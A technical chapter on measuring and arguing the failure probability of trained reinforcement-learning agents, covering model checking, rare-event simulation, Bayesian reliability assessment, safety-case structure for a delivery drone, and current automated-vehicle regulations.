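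## Measuring the failure probability of the finished agent

Once the designers freeze a policy, the share of missions on which it fails does not depend on how they found it, so an auditor could reasonably ask why the training objective matters. The drone that takes the detour and carries on in strong wind fails on 1% of missions, whether its designers minimised CVaR of the total outcome, tuned a nested score or wrote the rules by hand. If the auditor can measure that 1% directly, there is no need to interpret a score.

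This objection is correct when the policy is fixed, fails often enough for testers to count the failures, and operates in conditions like those of the tests. Many safety targets require failure probabilities far too low to measure by counting, so it matters how small a probability each method can measure and what assumptions it relies on.

### Calculating the probability on a model

An auditor who has a model of the drone and its surroundings can compute the failure probability with the same recursion that designers use to train on the mission target, but with the policy fixed. The probability of failing within k steps is the average, over the possible next states, of the probability of failing within k − 1 steps. Engineers call this method probabilistic model checking. On a finite model the answer is exact, and a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes no longer to compute than one of 10%.

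The auditor has to check the policy that will fly. Some trained policies choose their actions at random. One earlier method assumed that these policies always take the most probable action, so it can report a failure probability of zero for a policy that picks a fatal action 1% of the time. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2024) avoids this by building the model from every action with a positive probability.

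Neural networks that control continuous positions and speeds are harder to check. In *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bacci and Parker (2020) trained one network to balance a pendulum and another to balance a pole on a moving cart. They added a fault that makes the controller carry out its chosen action twice with 20% probability. The failure probability from a single starting state is easy to calculate, because each step has two possible results and seven steps give at most 128 histories. But an auditor wants a bound that covers a range of starting positions and speeds, which contains infinitely many states.

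Bacci and Parker's program, MOSAIC, groups the states into boxes. It divides each box into pieces until the network picks the same action throughout each piece, then computes a new box containing every state that piece could lead to. A box that touches the failure region counts as failed. When a box has several pieces, the program uses the highest failure probability among them. These choices can only raise the computed probability, so it is an upper bound on the true one. If the bound is too high, the program splits the starting box and tries again.

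Bacci and Parker computed bounds on the probability of failure for up to seven steps. The pendulum's state has two variables, and its model grew to about 160,000 boxes, or 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting. The cart's state has four variables, and its model needed up to 75,000 boxes. The calculations took roughly 50 minutes for the pendulum and 30 minutes for the cart. For part of the pendulum's starting range, the upper bound was zero, which proves that the modelled pendulum cannot fail from there within seven steps.

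The bounds can be very loose. In a follow-up, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the bound on a simulated cruise control's failure probability ranged from 3.1% to 62%, depending on the shape of the regions and how finely the program divided them. The horizons were between 6 and 20 steps, typically the longest that the program could handle in three hours. For a drone that makes ten decisions per second, 20 steps last two seconds. Even the 3.1% bound couldn't show an auditor that the cruise control meets a cap of 1 in 10,000, although its true failure probability may be much lower.

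Most mature tools for verifying trained policies check one decision at a time. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, warn that a policy can pass such a check at every step and still fail because small errors build up. Some tools map the situations in which a network picks an unsafe action. On one benchmark in the survey, computing an exact map took 6,352 seconds, while a sampling method found about 90% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds.

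These maps show testers where to look, but the size of an unsafe region is not the probability that the drone enters it. Checks of networks that keep a learned memory of earlier steps have the same limitation. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports average violation rates of about 1% for navigation on a 4 × 4 grid and 13% on an 8 × 8 grid. The rates cover the memory states the network could reach, and an agent may reach some of them on every mission and others almost never.

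Every calculation of this kind depends on the model. Marzari and colleagues note that most methods assume known or accurately approximated dynamics. According to *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025), the surroundings of a large system are too complicated to write down the probability of every transition. A computed failure rate of 10⁻⁹ for a drone is therefore no more credible than the wind model used to compute it.

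### Simulated missions and the rule of three

To simulate missions, testers need a program that generates them, but not a table of every transition. They run N missions and divide the number of failures by N. If the true failure probability is p, the variance of this estimate is p(1 − p)/N, so for small p the typical error, as a share of p, is about

1/√(N × p)

If the agent fails a mission with probability p, the expected number of failures in N missions is N × p. Estimating p with an error of 10% takes about 100 failures, which means running a million missions if p is 1 in 10,000. The developers of ACAS X could run millions of simulated encounters, but a detailed drone simulator may be too slow for that.

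Testers can also draw a conclusion when nothing fails. The chance that n independent missions all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with such a result, set this chance to 5%. For small p, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so

n × p ≈ −log 0.05 ≈ 3

If there are no failures in n missions, the testers can therefore state with 95% confidence that p is at most 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. The 95% means that if p were above 3/n, the chance of seeing no failures would have been at most 5%. It does not mean that the drone has a 95% probability of meeting the limit.

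### Ten thousand left turns without a collision

*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) lets readers compare a model-based guarantee with a simulated test of the same agent. The researchers trained a simulated car to turn left at a junction without traffic lights. Before training, they computed the highest achievable probability of finishing the turn without a collision for every state and action on a grid. They then let the car choose only among actions for which this probability was above 0.9999. In states with no such action, the car took the safest one.

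They ran 10,000 simulations of each policy. With both another car and a pedestrian at the junction, the results were:

| Policy | Collision rate | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 3.62% | 42.1 |
| Trained with a penalty for collisions | 0.96% | 22.2 |
| Trained on permitted actions only | 0 | 28.5 |
| Random choice among permitted actions | 0 | 87.3 |

Raising the collision penalty did not solve the problem. When the penalty was five times the reward for finishing the turn, the car trained with it stayed where it was.

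The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴ on the collision probability after 10,000 runs without a collision. The model-based threshold is stricter, allowing a risk of 10⁻⁴, and testers would need 30,000 collision-free simulated runs to support it. Bouton and colleagues acknowledge that collisions might appear in a longer test.

However, the threshold does not strictly bound the trained policy's collision probability. The calculation assumes that the car drives as safely as possible after its current action, but the check starts afresh at each step, so the car may next pick another action with a risk of almost 10⁻⁴. This is the same mistake as renewing a mission's risk budget every hour. If the car took nearly the full permitted risk at all 28 steps, its collision probability would be close to 0.3%, and 10,000 turns would produce about 28 collisions. The simulations produced none,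 which practically rules out this worst case. They support a weaker bound than the calculation does, but they don't rely on its assumption about later actions.

The calculation and the 10,000 simulated runs share some assumptions about other people's behaviour. For example, both assume that a pedestrian crosses at between 0 and 2 metres per second, so neither covers a child running into the road.

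### Making rare failures common in simulation

With importance sampling, testers can simulate fewer missions by making failures more frequent and then correcting for the change. They weight each simulated mission by its probability under the real conditions divided by its probability under the altered ones. To estimate the failure probability, they add up the weights of the failed missions and divide by the total number of simulated missions.

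Take the drone with a 1% chance of meeting strong wind and, if it does, a 1% chance of failing, so that p is 1 in 10,000. Suppose the testers raise both chances to 50%. A quarter of the simulated missions now fail, and each failure has a weight of (0.01/0.5) × (0.01/0.5) = 0.0004. The average is 0.25 × 0.0004 = 0.0001, as it should be. The variance per mission is

0.25 × 0.0004² − 0.0001² = 3 × 10⁻⁸

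compared with about 10⁻⁴ in plain simulation. For an error of 10%, the variance of the average has to be (10⁻⁵)² = 10⁻¹⁰. The testers reach this with 300 missions instead of a million.

*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) states that the method requires an altered simulator that can produce every failure the real conditions can. Even then, the result can mislead if the testers overlook one kind of failure. Suppose the same drone also has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a fatal motor fault in calm air, and the testers leave this chance unchanged in the simulator. About 150 of their 300 missions are calm, so they have a 98.5% chance of seeing no motor fault. If they see none, they would report a failure probability near 1 in 10,000, with a small apparent error, when the true figure is about twice as high.

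Designers who trained with nested CVaR already have a rough version of an altered simulator. At a level of 5%, the imagined opponent raises both of the drone's 1% chances to 20%. Simulated missions then fail 4% of the time, which is the nested score, and each failure has a weight of 1/400. Estimating the failure probability with an error of 10% takes about 2,400 missions, more than with the testers' own choice but far fewer than a million. However, the opponent can reduce the probability of milder dangers to zero, so testers would have to mix in some ordinary missions.

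Splitting is another way to simulate rare failures, and subset simulation is a closely related method. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) describes how subset simulation breaks a rare event into a sequence of more frequent ones. For the drone, testers could save every simulated situation in which it comes within 10 metres of a power line. They would start new runs from those situations, see how many come within 5 metres, and then repeat this for 2 metres and for contact. If each of the four stages has a probability of 10%, the probability of contact is 1 in 10,000.

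With 1,000 runs at a stage, the variance relative to the square of the stage's probability is 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009. Over four independent stages this adds up to about 0.036, which gives a relative error of 19% from 4,000 runs. Plain simulation would need about 280,000 missions for the same precision. In practice the error is larger, because many runs begin from the same few situations. Splitting also requires a failure that develops gradually, so it doesn't work for a motor that stops without warning, which has no intermediate stage.

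### Counting failure-free hours

Real flights remove the errors of the simulator, but they happen in real time. If failures arrive at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is exp(−λt). Setting this to 5% gives λ = 3/t, so the rule of three also works for hours:

| Target per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | One drone flying without a break | 1,000 drones flying 10 hours a day |
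|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁴ | 3.4 years | 3 days |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 340 years | 300 days |
| 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years | 8 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 × 10⁹ | 340,000 years | 820 years |

A drone that only just meets its target will probably not pass the test. With a true rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, it has a 5% chance of completing 3 × 10⁷ hours without a failure. If it is ten times safer than the target requires, the chance is 74%. Allowing one failure gives a drone that is safer than its target a better chance of passing, but the test needs more hours because the 3 in the rule becomes 4.74.

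In 1993, two pairs of researchers concluded that testing could not feasibly show that software meets aviation's strictest safety targets. One pair, Butler and Finelli, considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ probability of failing on a 10-hour flight in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Such a system would run for an average of about 10¹⁰ hours before failing. Even with 10,000 copies on test at once, the first failure would be expected after 114 years.

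Butler and Finelli of NASA also considered whether testers could save time by repairing each bug and extrapolating the improvement. They fitted a trend to data from six programs. Even if the trend continued, finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. They found one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. If a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough. The exception does not apply to a flight controller, because it handles ten or more inputs per second.

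Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the problem by asking what a clean record should make an observer believe. For an observer with no earlier knowledge of the system, the probability that it survives t more hours after t₀ failure-free ones is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another 1,000 is 50%, and the probability of surviving another million is 0.1%. An observer who wants much more confidence than this must already have most of it before the test. Strict targets can still be reasonable for one system among many. At a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

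Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) judged in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that the basic message still held. Cheaper computers had made very large simulated tests feasible, but this shifted the doubt to whether the test equipment works properly and whether the program that checks the results can detect a failure. They also denied having set a universal numerical limit, since the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

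Conditional limits are often easier to test than totals. The power-line drone, for example, may fail in at most 1 in 100 missions in which it loses a motor. If drones lose a motor on 1 mission in 10,000, testers would need three million missions to observe 300 such cases. But they can switch off a motor on purpose, and 300 such flights without a failure support the limit. They have to vary when and where they switch it off realistically, because losing a motor in a gust beside a pylon is worse than losing it in open air.

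Car fleets cover far more distance than any drone test programme. The fatality rate for human drivers in the United States was 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ per mile in 2013, so the rule of three requires 275 million fatality-free miles to show that a driverless car is no worse. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, report that Waymo's driverless cars had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads at the time, less than a tenth of that distance. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 200 miles a day would need almost four years to cover the full distance. At an average of 20 miles per hour, 275 million miles take about 14 million hours and support a bound of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. A large fleet can therefore come close to demonstrating 10⁻⁷ per hour, but only after years on public roads.

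### Adding earlier evidence

Conservative Bayesian inference can reduce the number of test miles needed by counting what the assessor already knows. A standard Bayesian calculation starts with a complete probability distribution for the unknown failure rate, which few assessors could justify. In the conservative version, the assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the rate is no higher than some engineering goal. Many distributions fit this belief, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the safety claim after the test.

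Let θ be the initial confidence, ε the engineering goal, and p the limit that the assessor wants to support. After n failure-free miles, the worst distribution puts a probability of θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above p. The final confidence is then approximately

θ × exp(−εn) / [ θ × exp(−εn) + (1 − θ) × exp(−pn) ]

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human fatality rate and ε to a hundredth of it. With θ = 90%, the car needs 69 million fatality-free miles to reach a final confidence of 95%. With θ = 10%, it needs 476 million, well above the 275 million that the rule of three requires.

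The smaller figure of 69 million miles only raises the assessor's confidence from 90% to 95%. The initial 90% must rest on other evidence, such as the verification of a simple backup system that stops the car. No amount of fatality-free driving can support a limit below ε, since the assessor stated no belief about lower rates. A single fatality also greatly increases the mileage needed. To support a rate of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ per mile after one fatality, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs 3.9 billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion for one who starts with a uniform distribution.

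*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) drops the assumption that tests are independent. Without it, a sceptical assessor's confidence in the software rises at first as failure-free tests accumulate, then falls towards zero, because a very long run of successes may mean that the tests keep repeating the same easy conditions. For example, 100,000 drone flights over one field in summer provide little evidence about how the drone will perform in the mountains in winter.

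Even the number of failures can be uncertain if a damaged log leaves doubt about what went wrong. In this case, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) computes the confidence for every possible classification of the failures and keeps the lowest.

### Updates that restart the count

All of this evidence applies only to the policy that was tested. When designers release a new version, a strict auditor would reset the count of failure-free hours to zero. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is slightly less strict and calls for some road testing of each software version.

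Zhao and colleagues calculate how much an assessor can rely on an old version's driving record when evaluating a new one. Suppose version A has driven 69 million fatality-free miles, and the assessor wants the same 95% confidence in version B. If the assessor is certain that B is no worse than A, B needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, B needs 19 million miles, and at 80% it needs 170 million, which is more than A needed. B can need more because the assessor had a strong belief about A's engineering goal but knows B only by comparison with A.

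*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) recalls a 1997 argument by Littlewood and Wright that, after a failure and repair, discarding the test record and starting again is less conservative than keeping the record and assuming that the repair changed nothing. Discarding the record erases the failure along with the successes.

Agents that keep learning after release make the problem worse, because the policy may change after every mission. A record of 30 million hours would then cover thousands of policies, most of which no longer exist. Replanning is less of an obstacle. If the planner's software is fixed and the drone carries its risk budget forward, the planner and budget together form a fixed policy on the augmented state. Testers can measure its failure probability as long as they fly whole missions. If they test each hour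 separately with a new budget, they will miss any fault that resets the budget in flight.

### Conditions outside the tests

A change of surroundings can invalidate an agent's record even if its software stays the same. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a driverless car that has driven without failure in winter and will now drive in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and 80% confident in each season that the failure probability per scenario is at most 10⁻⁴. The assessor wants to show that the summer probability is at most 10⁻³. After 200 failure-free summer scenarios, confidence in this claim is 84.4% without the winter record and 89.9% with 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios. Those 1,000 scenarios add about as much confidence as 120 in summer would, and further winter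 driving adds very little.

For conditions that nobody has tested, an auditor can assume the worst. Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, count every use outside the tested scope as a failure. If q is the probability of leaving the scope and r the tested failure probability inside it, the total is at most

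r × (1 − q) + q

In an example from Kläs and colleagues, a component that recognises stop signs has a target failure probability of 0.002 and a probability q of 0.0005 of being used outside its scope, so the tests have to show a failure probability of about 0.0015. The correction is small because the target is lenient. With a target of 10⁻⁶ per mission, the drone could leave its tested conditions on at most one mission in a million. Few operators could guarantee that the weather would stay within those conditions so reliably, and Kläs and colleagues note that estimates of q usually rely partly on expert judgement.

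The training objective matters most in these untested conditions, because the agent's behaviour there depends on what its designers rewarded. If a drone loses satellite navigation and its main sensor together on one mission in a million, training on the mission average gives it almost no incentive to learn a good response, and ordinary tests will not reveal the weakness. A nested objective or a conditional limit can provide that incentive if the model includes the state in which both have failed.

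### Comparing predicted failures with observed ones

A mission-level objective has a different advantage, which is that an agent that minimises the mission failure probability, or keeps it under a cap, comes with a predicted failure probability that testers can check. If the model predicts 1 in 1,000, testers should see about 10 failures in 10,000 missions. If they see 20, the model is probably wrong, because a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce 20 or more failures only about 0.3% of the time.

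A nested score doesn't allow this comparison. Of the two drones that shared a score of 0.04, one would fail about once in 10,000 missions and the other about 20 times. Designers can still get a prediction by running the recursion again with a plain average, so the mission-level objective is better mainly because it provides a prediction from the start and a new one with every update. This is more useful for an agent that changes often, since designers can reject an update before it flies if its predicted failure probability is above the cap.

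Any error in the model affects the predicted failure probability, and training can make the prediction worse. Suppose two routes both fail on 2 missions in 1,000, but the model predicts 1 in 1,000 for the first and 3 in 1,000 for the second. An agent that minimises the predicted failure probability takes the first route and fails twice as often as predicted. In general, such an agent favours actions whose danger the model understates. The audited number is therefore the prediction most likely to be too low, so the designers need to estimate it again with a separate model or real flights.

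Test flights reveal the gap between the predicted and true failure probabilities only when failures are frequent enough. If the model predicts 10⁻⁶ per mission and the truth is 10⁻⁵, the chance of a clean record over 10,000 missions is 99% under the prediction and 90% in reality, so the testers would learn almost nothing from a clean record. They can instead check the model's predictions for more common events that can lead to a failure, such as gusts, lost sensors or passes within 5 metres of a power line. If the model predicts 100 close passes and the drone makes 300, the testers know that something is wrong long before the first crash. Even if the model predicts the number of close passes correctly, the testers still rely on it for the probability that a close pass becomes a collision.

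## Writing and reviewing the safety-case argument

To turn a predicted failure probability and a good test record into a safety case, the designers have to write down which claim each result supports and what else must be true for it to do so. A reviewer can then check each step of the argument separately. One published method for learned agents includes a worked example in which a limit per mission is replaced by a limit on an average before testing.

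### AMLAS-RL and its delivery vehicle

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapt AMLAS, an existing method for building safety arguments about machine-learning components. AMLAS suits components that learn from a fixed set of labelled examples. The adapted method, AMLAS-RL, suits agents that learn by acting. It has six stages, and each produces a piece of written argument with its evidence:

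1. Scoping. The team describes the system and its surroundings, and decides which safety requirements the agent must meet.
2. Requirements. The team restates them in a form that the agent's engineers can use.
3. Data. The agent has no fixed dataset, so the team writes plans for training, internal testing and independent verification.
4. Learning. The developers train one or more agents, log the reward function and other design choices, and run the internal tests.
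5. Verification. A separate team tests the chosen agent, following a plan that the developers have not seen.
6. Deployment. The team tests the agent inside the complete system and logs the sequences of behaviour that lead to faults.

If the agent fails a stage, the team goes back to an earlier one.

In the worked example, a simulated wheeled vehicle carries goods to a random destination, past an obstacle and several unsafe zones, with enough energy for 250 steps. It must arrive before the energy runs out on at least 60% of missions, hit the obstacle on at most 10%, and spend no more than 20 steps in unsafe zones. In training it earns a reward for progress towards the destination and pays a penalty of 0.1 for each step in an unsafe zone and 10 for a collision. The resulting score is not a probability of anything, so the evidence has to come from counting outcomes:

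| | Requirement | Developers' 1,000 trials | Verifiers' 500 random trials | 250 trials starting near the obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 on a mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hit the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

For the last column, the verifiers ran 5,000 more trials and used them to estimate how often the vehicle moves from one simplified state to another. The program PRISM then calculated the results from the resulting model. Imrie and colleagues conclude that the vehicle complies in general but breaks the arrival and unsafe-zone requirements when it starts near the obstacle, so they advise the team to return to stage 3.

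A reviewer could dispute some of this, because an arrival rate of 60.2% in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true rate below 58%. If the true rate were 60.4%, the team would need about 40,000 trials for an even chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it is above 60%. The 57.6% near the obstacle is less than one standard error below the requirement, so it is only weak evidence of a breach. The collision limit has better support, but 7.56% of 1,000 trials would be 75.6 collisions, so either the rate or the number of trials must be slightly wrong.

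The unsafe-zone requirement has a more serious problem, because it limits every mission to 20 steps in unsafe zones but the tests report an average. If four missions spend 5 steps in unsafe zones and a fifth spends 60, the average is 16, which is within the limit even though a fifth of the missions break it. The verifiers could instead average a failure indicator over missions, where the indicator equals 1 once a mission's count passes 20. To calculate this average in PRISM, they would have to add the count so far to the state.

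The printed formulas contain slips too. The definitions use code 2 for a collision and code 3 for arrival, but the properties to be checked require code 2 on at least 60% of missions and code 3 on at most 10%, so as printed they require the vehicle to crash on most missions. The reward formula subtracts penalties that are already negative, which would reward collisions. The results suggest that the software implemented both correctly, but a reviewer should still ask for the code that ran, because a requirement stated correctly in English may be encoded wrongly in the model checker.

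### Splitting the target among sources of failure

Test failures should rarely use up the whole target, because a system can also fail in ways that the tests don't count. Kläs and colleagues divide a target among several such sources. Their stop-sign component may miss at most 0.2% of signs without a warning, and they want 99.99% confidence in this. With r for the miss rate in tests, ℓ for the share of test pictures with wrong labels, and q for the share of uses outside the tested scope, the scheme amounts to

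p ≤ (r + ℓ) × (1 − q) × (1 − d) + q × (1 − g)

Here d is the share of misses that a monitor catches in operation, and g is the share of out-of-scope uses that the system detects. (Kläs and colleagues leave out a tiny product of terms, which does not affect their figures.) Adding one source at a time changes the miss rate that the tests have to demonstrate:

| Sources counted so far | Highest miss rate allowed in tests |
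|---|---|
| Test failures only | 0.20% |
| Use outside the scope, 0.05% | 0.15% |
| A monitor that catches 30% of misses | 0.21% |
| A position check that catches 49.5% of out-of-scope uses | 0.25% |
| Wrong labels on 0.1% of pictures | 0.15% |

Wrong labels sharply lower the number of misses allowed because Kläs and colleagues assume that each one hides a miss. With 100,000 test pictures and no other sources of uncertainty, the component passes if it misses fewer than 149 signs. A label error rate of 0.1% lowers that limit to 64. The monitor caught 85 of about 200 misses, or 42.5%, but the safety case can use only 30% at the required confidence.

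Kläs and colleagues give no credit for elaborate out-of-scope detectors, because nobody has a representative sample of everything outside the scope. They do give credit for a position check. If half of all out-of-scope uses happen because the car has left Germany, and the check detects this 99% of the time, it catches 49.5% of all out-of-scope uses.

The allowed chance of error also has to be split among the estimates. If three separate estimates each have a 0.01% chance of being too favourable, the chance that at least one is too favourable can reach 0.03%, so the combined claim has only 99.97% confidence.

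The same scheme works for a delivery drone with a target of 2% failure per mission. Suppose 0.5% of missions leave the tested conditions, and the logs wrongly record another 0.1% as successes. The tests must then show a failure rate of at most 1.4%. With 1,000 test missions and 95% confidence, the drone can fail at most seven. If its true failure rate is 0.45%, it has a 91% chance of passing.

### Two limits for a delivery drone

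Suppose the regulator also requires the probability of failure to stay at or below 5% in every state the drone reaches. The direct route still exceeds the overall target, with a 4% probability of failure. The detour meets that target at 1%, but its probability of failure in strong wind is 10%, which is above the 5% limit. Only the detour with the option to turn back meets both limits, at 0.45% overall and 4.5% in strong wind.

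The safety case must first define "failure" and "any state". Here, a failure is a crash or a landing outside a marked site. If the regulator also counted undelivered parcels, turning back would be a failure, and at least 10% of missions would fail. "Any state" must be defined by a list of states, because no policy can meet the cap in a state without a safe option. We assume the regulator lists take-off, calm air and strong wind.

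### The argument for an agent trained on a nested objective

An agent that minimises nested CVaR at 5% takes the direct route, so its designers cannot write a valid argument. If they tune α to 20%, the agent takes the detour and turns back in strong wind. Its score is then 0.045/0.2 = 0.225 in strong wind and 0 in calm air, so its score at take-off is 0.5 × 0.225 = 0.1125.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
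|---|---|---|
| In strong wind, at most 4.97% of missions fail | The score of 0.225 and the ceiling 1 − (1 − v)^α | The score is exact, undiscounted and covers failure alone |
| In calm air, no missions fail | The score of 0 | The model includes every way to fail in calm air |
| At most 10% of missions meet strong wind | Weather records for the route | Future weather resembles the records |
| At most 0.5% of missions fail | 10% × 4.97% + 90% × 0 | The three claims above |
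| The drone flies the policy that the designers scored | Version records and a check of the stored policy | The drone neither learns nor replans in flight |

This argument succeeds because a nested objective gives a score for every state. The take-off score alone would not have been enough. It puts an upper bound of 2.36% on the drone's failure probability, which is above the target even though the true probability is 0.45%.

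The weakest step in the argument is the claim about strong wind. If the true score were 0.227 instead of 0.225, the ceiling would exceed 5%, and a neural network's score is unlikely to be that accurate. The designers can fix this by running the recursion again with a plain average, which gives 4.5% in strong wind and 0.45% at take-off. However, the argument then no longer uses the training score.

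Retraining can also cause a breach. Suppose a new weather model raises the probability of strong wind from 10% to 18%. The detour now fails on 0.81% of missions and still meets both limits, but its nested score rises to 0.9 × 0.225 = 0.2025, just above the direct route's 0.2. The retrained agent therefore switches to the direct route and fails on 4% of missions. The designers changed neither α nor the objective, so they would find the breach only by checking the outcomes again.

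### The argument for an agent trained on the mission target

If the designers look for the cheapest policy that satisfies both limits, E[F] ≤ 2% and P(F = 1 | strong wind) ≤ 5%, they have to rule out policies that choose between actions at random. Otherwise, if carrying on is cheaper than turning back, the solver can return a policy that carries on in an average of one windy mission out of eleven. The risk is 4.5% when the drone turns back and 10% when it carries on, so the average is exactly 5%. This policy meets the limit, but the drone flies one mission in eleven at twice the cap. If random choice is ruled out, the drone always turns back in strong wind.

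| Claim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| At most 2% of missions fail | A calculated probability of 0.45%, and at most seven failures in 1,000 whole test missions | At most 0.5% of missions leave the tested conditions, and the logs hide at most 0.1% |
| In strong wind, at most 5% of missions fail | A calculated probability of 4.5%, and separate tests in strong wind | The tests vary the wind, load and position as much as real missions do |
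| In calm air, at most 5% of missions fail | A calculated probability of 0, and the calm missions among the 1,000 | The model includes every way to fail in calm air |
| Both limits still hold if the drone replans | Logs showing that it carries its budget forward, with 4.5% left on entering strong wind | The record survives a restart |
| The drone flies the policy that the designers tested | Version records | No learning after release |

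The argument is again weakest in strong wind, because the 4.5% failure rate is so close to the 5% limit. If testers observe a rate of 4.5%, they need about 5,000 windy missions to show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 5%. Only one mission in ten is windy, so this would take about 50,000 missions in all. The designers will probably rely on a simulator instead, so the claim will depend on how accurately the simulator models gusts.

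Untested conditions use up the margin even faster. If the drone leaves the tested conditions on more than about one windy mission in 190, and each such mission counts as a failure, the total failure rate in strong wind exceeds 5%. An allowance of 0.5% over all missions doesn't rule this out, since unusual conditions may well coincide with strong wind. The better remedy is a safer manoeuvre. If turning back failed on only 3% of windy missions, about 350 tests would be enough.

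Both arguments depend on the same wind model, and a careful designer ends up using the same plain-average calculation in each. The argument for the mission-trained agent is shorter because the designers trained it on the quantities in the claims. Retraining it after an update to the weather model also optimizes for a policy within both limits, so the agent would keep to the detour if strong wind became more common.

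The nested agent may still do better in rare states that nobody listed, such as a failed sensor in heavy rain. Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, suggest judging a whole system by its outcomes on a set mission and a learned component by measures such as how it copes with a changed environment. On that view, designers could include a nested score as supporting evidence about rare states but leave it out of the claim about missions.

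Meeting the limits may not complete the safety case. The structure that Kläs and colleagues propose has a second branch for arguing that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. Under that branch, the designers would have to consider turning back even without the 5% cap, because turning back cuts the probability of mission failure by more than half.

### Questions for the reviewer

For each probability in the document, the reviewer should ask what counts as a failure, which missions the average covers, whether someone calculated the figure or counted it, and which version of the policy it describes. Five signs deserve particular suspicion:

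| Sign of trouble | What could go wrong with the drone | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A training score quoted as a probability | The score of 0.1125 reads as 11%, which is 25 times the true rate. With delivery rewards mixed in, a score could also look too low | The plain-average failure probability of the same policy |
| α quoted as a failure rate | With nested CVaR at 2%, every route scores 1, so the agent has no reason to avoid the direct route | Calculated or counted failures |
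| Discounted failure costs | With γ = 0.99 and a crossing 300 steps into the mission, the direct route's 4% reads as 0.2% | The same calculation without discounting |
| A budget that resets | On a round of four deliveries with a fresh 2% for each, up to 7.8% of rounds fail | Budget logs that run through every landing and restart |
| A target met only in the tuning scenarios | The drone copes with the steady winds used in tuning but not with gusts | The number of settings tried, and results on missions drawn after the policy was final |

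The reviewer can also vary each assumption until a claim fails. The claim about the mission total holds until strong wind affects 44% of missions, more than four times the assumed share. But the claim about strong wind fails if the drone's risk there rises from 4.5% to just over 5%. The reviewer should therefore spend most of the available time on the gust model and the turning manoeuvre.

Once an agent fails verification and the developers learn why, the hidden plan gives less protection. The verifiers should therefore test the retrained agent with new trials and, where they can, new kinds of difficult start.

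### What current rules make developers disclose

A reviewer can insist on answers only if the customer or the rules require them. Recent rules for driverless vehicles require evidence about outcomes, testing and management, but mostly leave the choice of figures to the manufacturer.

In a footnote, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) gives 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation as an "indicative" criterion for bringing fully automated vehicles to market. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it leads to no unreasonable risk compared with human-driven vehicles in similar service. EU rules limited sales of each vehicle type to 1,500 a year. A fleet of that size, driving ten hours a day, would need about five and a half years without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it meets the criterion, so manufacturers have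 to rely on other evidence at launch.

The EU application form has an entry for acceptance criteria and another for the "means by which the realization of ADS [automated driving system] logic is determined". An authority could use the second entry to ask about training, but that entry does not mention the training objective. The amendment of 3 March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), does not change the fatality figure. It adds rules for cars that park themselves, and the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria for their tests.

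Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's reading of the draft of the UN's June 2026 rules, describes their approach as based on safety assurance instead of explicit performance metrics. A proposal for the official guidance, recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, would have manufacturers explain how they apply the comparison with a competent human driver, and does not presume that any one approach is better.

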